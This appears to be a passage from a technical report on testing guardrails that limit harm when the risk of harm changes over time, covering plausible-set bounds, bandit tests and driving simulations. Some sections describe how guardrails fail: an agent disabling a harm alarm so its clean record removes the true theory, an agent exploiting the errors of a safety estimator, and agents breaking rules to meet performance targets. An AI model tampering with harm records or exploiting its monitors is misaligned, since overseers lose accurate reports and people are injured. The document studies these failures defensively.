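| Harm estimate that the guardrail compares with C | Deaths (explosions) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of harm | near zero for small C, many at C = 0.1 | generally higher than with the posterior average |
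| Average over the posterior | zero for small C, frequent for larger C | generally lower than with the true probability |
| Highest in the plausible set, α near 0 | few | low, even for larger C |
| Highest in the plausible set, α near 1 | frequent | higher, until early deaths reduce it |
| Theory with the highest posterior × harm | similar to α near 0 | similar to α near 0 |

With intermediate values of α, the plausible set performed similarly to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The rule from Proposition 3.3 (last row) was very cautious, even though the experiment violates its assumption of independent data.

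The threshold C limits the risk of each action, so the risk over a whole episode can be much higher. If every action had a 10% chance of an explosion, 93% of 25-round episodes would end in one. With E at 4.1, the cheating guardrail at C = 0.1 permits arms with a mean reward of up to 2, and pulling such arms for 25 rounds can bring the total risk to 35%.

To guarantee the bound with δ = 0.1, α must be below 0.1/1,024, or about 0.0001. The plausible set then contains all 1,024 theories at the start. For every arm, one of these theories has a 1 wherever the arm does. Under that theory, the arm's mean reward equals its number of ones. Because the guardrail must take this theory into account, at C = 0.1 it rejects every arm with three or more ones. In about 57% of episodes, all ten arms have at least three ones, so the episode ends before the first play.

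A larger α avoids this but weakens the guarantee. In a separate test, the learner picked arms uniformly, without a guardrail or explosions. For larger α, the estimate from the plausible set was at least as high as the true harm probability much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this was because of the less dangerous arms. For arms with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

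Each arm's reward distribution, and so its probability of harm, is fixed within an episode. The data are dependent only because the learner's policy changes as it learns. The experiment therefore does not test how well the guardrails handle changing harm.

### Choosing α when harm can change

The following extension of Bengio and colleagues' exploding bandit is original to this report. Suppose the hidden vector can change at most once, at any of the 24 points between rounds. There are 1,024 histories without a change and 24 × 1,024 × 1,023 with one, or about 25 million in total. If all of them have the same prior probability and δ is 0.1, α must be below 0.1/25 million, or about 4 in a billion.

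With such a small α, the guardrail needs much more evidence to rule out a theory. Suppose a wrong theory differs from the true one by 1 in an arm's mean reward. Ruling it out takes about 18 plays of that arm at α = 0.0001, but about 39 at α = 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is more than an episode allows.

A history in which the vector changes just before the next round fits all past data exactly as well as the same history without the change. With equal priors, the two histories also have equal posteriors. The set therefore always contains a history in which the vector is about to change to the worst possible one, so the guardrail blocks every arm with three or more ones until the end of the episode.

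A different prior can make the guardrail less cautious. Suppose the user gives the constant histories 99% of the prior and divides the remaining 1% among the others. An α of 0.00009 is then low enough to guarantee the bound if nothing changes. Each history with an imminent change has less than a millionth of the posterior of its constant counterpart, so it drops out of the set and the guardrail can learn which arms are safe. But the guarantee no longer holds if there is a change. Covering that case would require an α below 4 in 100 billion, which is lower than with equal priors.

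Ruling out some changes altogether helps more. If a change can affect only one position of the vector, there are about 247,000 histories, and α can be 100 times larger than with unrestricted changes. A change can then raise an arm's mean reward by at most 1, so once the learner has established that an arm's mean is 1, it can keep playing that arm at C = 0.1, where a mean of 2 is still permitted. This restriction has the same role as the drift limit in a drift-inflated bound, and the user has to justify it in the same way.

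The user can also include change in each theory, for example by assuming a 0.1% chance in every round that a new random vector replaces the old one. There is then one theory for each starting vector, and α can stay near 0.0001. However, the bound now applies to the probability of harm averaged over whether a change has occurred. Just after a change, before there is enough data to detect it, an arm's actual probability of harm can be far above this average.

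### When the true theory is missing

Both bounds require the true theory to be on the list. Suppose the user lists only two theories for a drug, a constant injury rate of 2% and a constant rate of 12%, and gives them equal priors. As in the earlier example, the true rate is 2% for the first 1,000 patients and 12% afterwards. The user sets δ = 0.1, α = 0.04 and C = 0.05.

After 1,000 patients, the data favour the 2% theory so strongly that the 12% theory is far outside the plausible set. Ignoring noise, it takes about 550 more patients to bring the 12% theory back into the set. During that time the guardrail permits the drug at an estimated risk of 2%, and the expected number of injuries is 66. Even a full-history average would have crossed the 5% limit sooner, after about 430 patients. This does not contradict Proposition 4.5, which does not cover a history that the user left out.

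The posterior may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories, one that the coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails by the same amount. Each theory's posterior comes arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 infinitely often. Similarly, if an arm's true harm probability is 0.5 and the learner considers only 0.4 and 0.6, it would repeatedly become almost certain that the probability is 0.4.

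For the hospital in the earlier sections, a list of theories might cover resistance, dose and a few kinds of contamination. A system that acts in many settings needs a far broader list. The forum note *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that checking whether such a list contains the true theory is as hard as the original safety problem.

Very unlikely situations cause a related problem, because the probability of harm given an event of probability zero is undefined. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic predictor called Scientist AI as a guardrail, suggests also rejecting questions whose premise has a probability below a small threshold.

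### Tampering with the record of harm

The learner usually sees a record of harm rather than the harm itself. One theory may define harm as an injury that occurred, which is the intended definition, and another as an injury that someone recorded. As long as the records are correct, both theories fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their posteriors stays at its prior value however much data the learner sees.

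After tampering, the data favour the wrong theory. Suppose an agent disables an alarm and then repeatedly takes an action that injures someone with probability 0.9. The theory about actual injuries gives a clean record a probability of 0.1, while the theory about recorded injuries gives it a probability of 1. Each clean record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the second theory by 10. If the two theories start out equally probable and α is 0.0001, five clean records remove the theory about actual injuries from the plausible set.

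The guardrail therefore has to prevent the first instance of tampering. Bengio and colleagues show that this is possible in principle. If α is small enough, both theories are very likely to be in the set until the record first fails. If the theory about actual injuries also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the attempt. This does not help a hospital whose reports were incomplete from the start, since its data would have favoured the wrong theory.

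### Excessive caution and imperfect estimates

Even a very large data set can be consistent with some simple theory that classifies a harmless action as harmful. If that theory stays in the plausible set, the guardrail blocks the action indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit the resulting loss, but suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. The demonstrations could rule out some of these mistaken theories without the learner taking the risk itself.

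The exploding bandit has few enough theories for a computer to calculate every posterior exactly. For larger problems, the researchers suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors, but finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating posteriors. Bengio points out that the estimates can approach the true posterior with more computing power and no more data. However, more computing power does not help if an arm's harm has changed since the learner last played it.

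Errors in the estimates also matter more when another system chooses the actions. Suppose the estimator wrongly approves one dangerous action in 1,000. An agent that proposes dangerous actions at random will have about one in 1,000 approved, but an agent that has learned where the errors are can get approval every time. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends supplementing the estimates with independent verification and operational controls.

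### Comparing harm with and without the action

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different guardrail for the Scientist AI design. It uses the risk averaged over the posterior, as estimated by a trained predictor, instead of the risk under the worst plausible theory. In the example with three theories, it would use the 3.4% average, although the risk is 20% under one theory with a posterior of 0.06.

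The guardrail also withholds an answer if releasing it would make the log-odds of harm higher by α or more than withholding it would. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). This α limits added risk and is unrelated to the plausible set.

An increase in the probability of harm from 1% to 2% raises the log-odds by 0.70, and an increase from 40% to 50% raises them by 0.41. With α = 0.5, the guardrail blocks the first increase and permits the second, while a fixed 5% limit on harm would do the opposite. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume that withholding an action is the conservative option. Withholding can carry its own risk, as when a hospital leaves an infection untreated, and they note that such cases need a separate analysis.

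Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors let too much harm past the guardrail. The bound is the product of two factors. The first is the largest share of such predictors at any level of training loss before training starts, and the second is a limit on how much training can increase that share. They argue that both factors are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and the training never rewards such errors. They acknowledge that neither factor can be computed directly in practice.

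The theorem also measures harm using the posterior rather than the true probabilities. If the data do not reveal that a drug has become more dangerous, a predictor that matches the posterior exactly can approve the drug and still count as safe. The framework allows harm to change, but it assumes that every future event follows a causal mechanism that also operated in the past. This can hold for a drug that slowly builds up in the body, but not for a new cause of injury.

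Finally, risks that are acceptable individually can add up. If each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and the increases add together, a probability of 0.1% grows to about 13%, even though every answer passes a guardrail with α = 0.5. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore require a separate check on the total. When the number of answers is fixed, they suggest dividing an overall risk budget among the answers. With a total budget of 0.5 and 100 answers, each answer could add at most 0.005.

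## Testing a safety constraint while harms change

The guarantees in the earlier sections depend on assumptions about how harm changes, and many contain constants too large to be useful at ordinary horizons. A user who wants to know whether a particular learner respects a harm limit therefore has to test it. A simulated bandit is a good place to start, because the tester sets each arm's true harm and can calculate exactly how far the learner exceeded the limit. In a real setting, such as a hospital, the tester can only estimate this from records.

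### A two-armed test

After each play, the learner should receive reward and harm as separate signals. The more harmful arm should also be the more rewarding one, because otherwise a learner that ignores harm will avoid the harmful arm anyway and pass the test. The exploding bandit has this conflict between reward and harm, but it has no separate harm signal.

Suppose a test lasts 200 rounds and the harm limit is 0.05. The safe arm has a reward of 0.4 and a harm probability of 0.01 throughout. The risky arm has a reward of 0.6 and the same rising harm as the arm in the earlier example, 0.01 + 0.001t in round t, so it is over the limit from round 41 onwards. The tester compares four policies:

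- The reward-only learner always plays the risky arm.
- The full-history learner plays the risky arm until that arm's average harm exceeds 0.05, then switches to the safe arm for good.
- The oracle knows every arm's current harm and plays the most rewarding arm within the limit.
- The always-safe policy never plays the risky arm.

The oracle shows how much reward the limit permits, and the always-safe policy shows how much a user can earn without trying the risky arm. Any learner that stays within the limit in every round will earn a reward between the two.

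Four measures describe how well a learner handles the change. The tester computes positive violation from the true harm of each arm played. The delay is the number of rounds the learner keeps playing an arm after it becomes unsafe. Worst-round harm is the highest harm of any arm played. Reward lost to caution is the reward the learner gives up by playing the safe arm while the risky arm is still within the limit.

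The results are as follows, if the observed average harm always equals its expected value.

| Policy | Reward | Harmful events | Positive violation | Delay | Worst round | Lost to caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-only | 120 | 22.1 | 12.88 | never leaves | 0.21 | 0 |
| Full-history | 96 | 5.2 | 0.82 | 40 rounds | 0.09 | 0 |
| Oracle | 88 | 2.8 | 0 | none | 0.05 | 0 |
| Always-safe | 80 | 2.0 | 0 | none | 0.01 | 8 |

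As in the earlier example, the full-history learner stays with the risky arm until round 80. It earns 8 units more than the oracle, all of them from unsafe rounds. Total reward is therefore a poor measure of caution, since a learner that loses reward by being too cautious early can regain it by taking too much risk later.

The oracle has to follow the same kind of limit as the learner. If the limit applied to total harm instead, it would allow 10 harmful events over the run. An oracle could then play the risky arm for the first 125 rounds and earn 105, although the harm in round 125 would be 0.135.

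### Why counting harmful events is not enough

The full-history learner exceeds the limit in 40 rounds but causes only 5.2 harmful events, so it would pass a test of their total number.

A learner can also have a low count of harmful events even if some rounds are very dangerous. Suppose it plays the safe arm for 196 rounds and the risky arm for the last four. It causes about 2.8 harmful events on average, the same as the oracle, but the probability of harm is more than 20% in each of the last four rounds.

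Chance makes the counts harder to interpret. In a single run of each, the full-history learner has about a 25% chance of causing no more harmful events than the oracle. Rarer harms make this worse. If the limit and all the harm probabilities were 100 times smaller, about 95% of the full-history learner's runs would contain no harmful event. The tester can avoid this noise by calculating the measures from the true probabilities, while the learner still sees only the events.

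The learner's decisions also depend on chance. The table assumes that the full-history learner leaves the risky arm after round 80, but when harms are random yes-or-no events, it rarely leaves then. A single harmful event in the first 19 rounds pushes its average harm above 0.05. In about 45% of runs, it leaves while the arm is still safe. In about 31%, it is still playing the arm after round 80, and in about 20%, after round 100. The tester therefore needs many runs and should report the spread of results as well as the average.

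Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, found a similar problem with reward. They trained small language models on bandits whose arms never changed. One model, rewarded for making the same choices as UCB, played the best of five arms in 85.7% of rounds, compared with 80.6% for UCB. But in five of 64 runs it never played the best arm again after round 50, compared with two runs for UCB and none for the model before training. Average regret alone would have made the trained model look better without revealing these failures.

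### Varying the speed and shape of the change

A learner that copes with a steady rise in harm may fail when harm jumps. The next table shows how the full-history learner responds to three patterns of harm in the risky arm, again without noise.

| Harm of the risky arm | Rounds played over the limit | Worst round | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.001 per round from 0.01 | 40 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
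| Jumps from 0.01 to 0.21 after round 40 | 11 | 0.21 | 1.76 |
| 0.21 in rounds 41 to 45, otherwise 0.01 | 5 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

The brief spike produces the lowest positive violation, although the learner does not respond to it. The learner's average harm peaks at about 0.03, so it plays the risky arm throughout, and the violation stops only because the arm becomes safe again. The tester should therefore compare different learners on the same pattern of harm, not one learner's scores across patterns.

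Slow changes can do more damage than fast ones. If harm rises by only 0.0002 per round, the risky arm reaches the limit in round 200 and the full-history learner leaves it after round 400. The positive violation is then about 4, five times as large as before. A test of 200 rounds would end before the arm became unsafe, so the horizon has to be long enough to reveal the slowest change of interest.

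Tests of reward-seeking bandits already vary how rewards change. *NCCL-BOT* (2026) tests a bandit that tunes communication between processors, using rewards from real measurements. The test includes a case without change, an abrupt swap of two arms' rewards at step 50, and a gradual swap between steps 35 and 65. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) uses 50,000 rounds and places jumps at random, on average about 76, 660 or 5,700 rounds apart. Random timing prevents a learner from doing well just because its window or restart interval fits the schedule. The paper also tests steady drift from the first round to the last.

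There seems to be no published bandit benchmark in which harms escalate by design, though one may exist under another name. Si Salem's experiment with BCOMD moved harms between arms in jumps, so no arm's harm grew gradually. *ParetoBandit* (2026) comes close in that it is designed for drift in both prices and answer quality. It sends each request to one of several language models under a spending limit. However, it limits money rather than harm, so a cheap request can offset an expensive one.

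A test should also include an arm that becomes safe, because a learner that permanently abandons every suspicious arm would otherwise look ideal. Suppose a third arm has a reward of 0.5 and a harm that starts at about 0.15 and falls by 0.001 per round to 0.02. Its harm comes within the limit in round 100, so the oracle switches to it then and earns 98.1 over the run instead of 88. A learner that never returns to this arm misses the extra 10.1 units.

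A learner can't discover this improvement from its own plays without risking harm, so a fair test would either count this loss separately or give the learner another source of data, such as delayed reports from another hospital.

### Fixing what the learner is told

The same test can be trivial or impossible depending on what the learner knows. A cautious learner plays the risky arm only if it can show that the arm is within the limit.

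| What the learner is told about the risky arm | Plays of the risky arm | Reward lost to caution |
|---|---|---|
| Harm starts at 0.01 and rises by at most 0.001 per round | 40 | 0 |
| Harm starts at 0.01 and rises by at most 0.002 per round | 20 | 4 |
| Harm changes by at most 0.001 per round, starting value unknown | 0 | 8 |

In the first case, the learner matches the oracle without using any data, because it can calculate the last safe round in advance. In the third, the learner could never prove that the harm is below 0.077 (by the earlier formula for clean records), so it always plays the safe arm. Comparing these three learners would mostly measure how good their information is.

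The tester should give every learner the same information and publish it with the results. This includes the harm limit, the horizon, any arm known to be safe, and any cap on how fast harm can change. The same applies to whether learners see the harm of arms they did not play, and how long harm reports take to arrive.

A harmful event should not end the run. If it did, half of the reward-only learner's runs would be over by round 28, and about 71% by round 40, before the risky arm exceeded the limit. The tester would learn little about how the learner responds to an unsafe arm. Ending the run also changes the learner's incentives, because the learner loses all later rewards. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study bandits in which the run stops when the agent's resources run out. They find that the threat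 of termination can make a rational agent seek or avoid risk against the wishes of the person it acts for. If harm ended the run, a learner might avoid harm in the test only to keep playing, and ignore the limit in a real application where harm falls on someone else.

### Driving simulations

Better evidence on changing harms comes from reinforcement learning, where actions also affect what happens next. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) trained two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, to merge onto a simulated highway. Each episode has a context, such as traffic density and how aggressively other drivers behave, that stays fixed during the episode but may change before the next one.

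Some of the cars had a safety layer that estimated the context from the first moments of an episode. The layer predicted how little space the car might have over the next steps and rejected any manoeuvre that could bring it too close to another vehicle. If the layer rejected every manoeuvre, the car took a cautious action such as braking. The table gives the percentage of collisions.

| Chance of a context switch | DQN alone | PPO alone | DQN with layer | PPO with layer |
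|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.55 | 5.44 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 9.34 | 5.72 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 9.90 | 10.95 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 18.83 | 16.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 19.12 | 16.56 | 0.95 | 0.20 |

As switches became more frequent, collisions without the layer became 3 to 3.5 times as common. With the layer, the collision rate stayed below 1% and did not rise steadily.

The study also tested simpler versions of the method at a 30% chance of a switch. A fixed safety rule reduced collisions from 17.5% to 6.7%, and a rule adapted to the current context reduced them to 2.7%. Forecasting future contexts reduced the rate to 2.0%, and allowing for errors in the forecasts reduced it to 0.2%. The fixed rule accounted for most of the reduction but still left about 30 times as many collisions as the full method.

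These results come from only three training runs per setting. The danger never grew during an episode, so the study does not test a response to escalating harm. A run without switches contains only one context, so some of the increase in collisions may come from harder contexts rather than from switching. At a 30% chance of a switch, the full method earned more reward than driving without the layer, 11.7 compared with 10.5. Because safe driving also earned more reward, the learner did not have to trade reward against harm, which a test of a harm limit requires.

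Tomashevskiy also reports fewer collisions on three other road layouts. The layer reduced collisions from 6.2% to 0.5% on an intersection and from 7.9% to 0.4% on a racetrack. The figures for the third layout, a straight highway, are 11.76% without the layer and 0.34% with it. These are exactly the averages of the merging results in the table above, so the row may be mislabelled.

The accompanying theorem gives a much weaker assurance than the measured rates. If the context estimate fails with probability α and each prediction of clearance fails with probability q, the car keeps enough distance for n steps with probability at least 1 − α − nq. With α = 0.025, q = 0.0025 and n = 10, that is 95%. Over 200 steps, the 5% failure bounds for the 20 blocks of 10 steps add up to 1, so the guaranteed probability of keeping enough distance throughout falls to zero.

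A companion study, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), shows the possible drawbacks of safety more clearly. It used the same merging task and averaged the results over 30 runs.

| Safety rule | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.1 | 177.6 |
| Fixed | 4.8 | 119.5 |
| Adaptive | 1.6 | 109.7 |

The fixed rule reduced reward by about 0.4 units for each violation it prevented. Switching to the adaptive rule reduced it by about 3 units for each further violation prevented. The study has no oracle, so it can't show how much of the lost reward a driver could have earned safely.

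The adaptive rule also had an advantage that a real car would lack, because its context detector read the traffic density, driver behaviour and sensor noise directly from the simulator. The experiment therefore tests whether the rule works when it is given the current conditions, not how well it would work if it had to infer them.

### Language models as bandit learners

*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models and 31 people on a four-armed bandit whose rewards drifted. Each had 300 rounds to earn as much reward as possible, and each prompt to a model included its earlier choices and rewards.

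The four arms started with mean rewards of 20, 40, 60 and 80. In each round, an arm's mean kept 98.36% of its distance from 50 and then moved up or down at random. The arm that started at 80 was therefore expected to fall to about 65 after 42 rounds. In the long run, an arm's mean typically varied by about 9 points around 50, so a learner had to keep checking arms it had rejected.

People had the lowest regret. Models that reasoned before answering did much better than those that answered at once, and two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, had lower regret than the three standard algorithms tested. But all three algorithms, including UCB, were versions designed for fixed arms, so the experiment does not show whether people or models would outperform a sliding-window rule.

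Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the choices. People tended to try arms whose current reward was uncertain, while language models without reasoning tended to avoid them. Reasoning reduced this tendency, but the language models still did little deliberate exploration. Their reliance on the apparently best arm peaked at around round 50, and they moved away from it only after enough evidence had built up against it. UCB had a similar early peak.

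If a model treated harm the same way, it might be slow to leave an arm that had become dangerous and might never detect that another had become safe. The experiment had no harm signal, so this is a hypothesis. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones could behave differently.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, observed even more persistent choices, but on arms whose reward probabilities never changed. One arm gave a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25. At the least random setting, three language models chose the better arm in 95% to 98% of rounds. After a round without a reward, they switched arms only 1% to 10% of the time.

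Staying with the better arm is the right choice when nothing changes, so these figures alone do not show a weakness. In a more telling second test, both arms gave a reward with probability 0.25. At the same setting, the models still chose one arm at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. This did not lower their expected reward, but the same habit could do so if the preferred arm got worse. Wang and colleagues leave arms that change over time to future work.

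### What a pass shows about larger systems

A learner that passes a bandit test can track a harm it observes and act on a limit it was given, at the speeds and in the patterns that the test contained. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. If 60 runs all stay within the limit, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the learner fails in less than about 5% of runs with the same speeds and patterns of harm. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* and Zhang and colleagues both used 15 runs, for which the figure is about 18%.

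A model that does well on one bandit may do badly on a slightly different one. Chen and colleagues trained a language model to calculate UCB's index on yes-or-no rewards. On bandits that sometimes gave negative rewards, it made basic arithmetic errors and then often didn't act on its own calculations. A version trained on both positive and negative rewards followed UCB closely in all the bandits they tried.

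Larger systems can fail in more ways. In a bandit problem, the tester lists the arms, labels the harm and sets the limit as a number. A hospital assistant that reads notes and writes prescriptions would first have to recognise that an action could injure someone. It might also be able to alter the record of harm, which a simple bandit learner cannot do.

A system may also understand a limit and break it anyway. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests for this with tasks in which breaking a rule helps an agent reach a performance target. The instructions are not malicious, and nobody tells the agent to break the rule. An accurate estimate of harm would not prevent this, because the agent already knows about the constraint. An agent that obeys every rule in the benchmark might still be slow to notice that a familiar action has become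 more dangerous, so a user needs to test for both problems.

Failing the simple test is more informative than passing it. If a learner stays too long with a dangerous arm despite a clear harm signal, an explicit limit and only two arms to choose from, a user has good reason not to rely on it in a larger system. An exception is when the larger system has information that the test withheld, such as an alarm that stops the action as soon as harm rises. The tester can then add the alarm to the bandit and repeat the test, including runs in which the alarm comes late or not at all.
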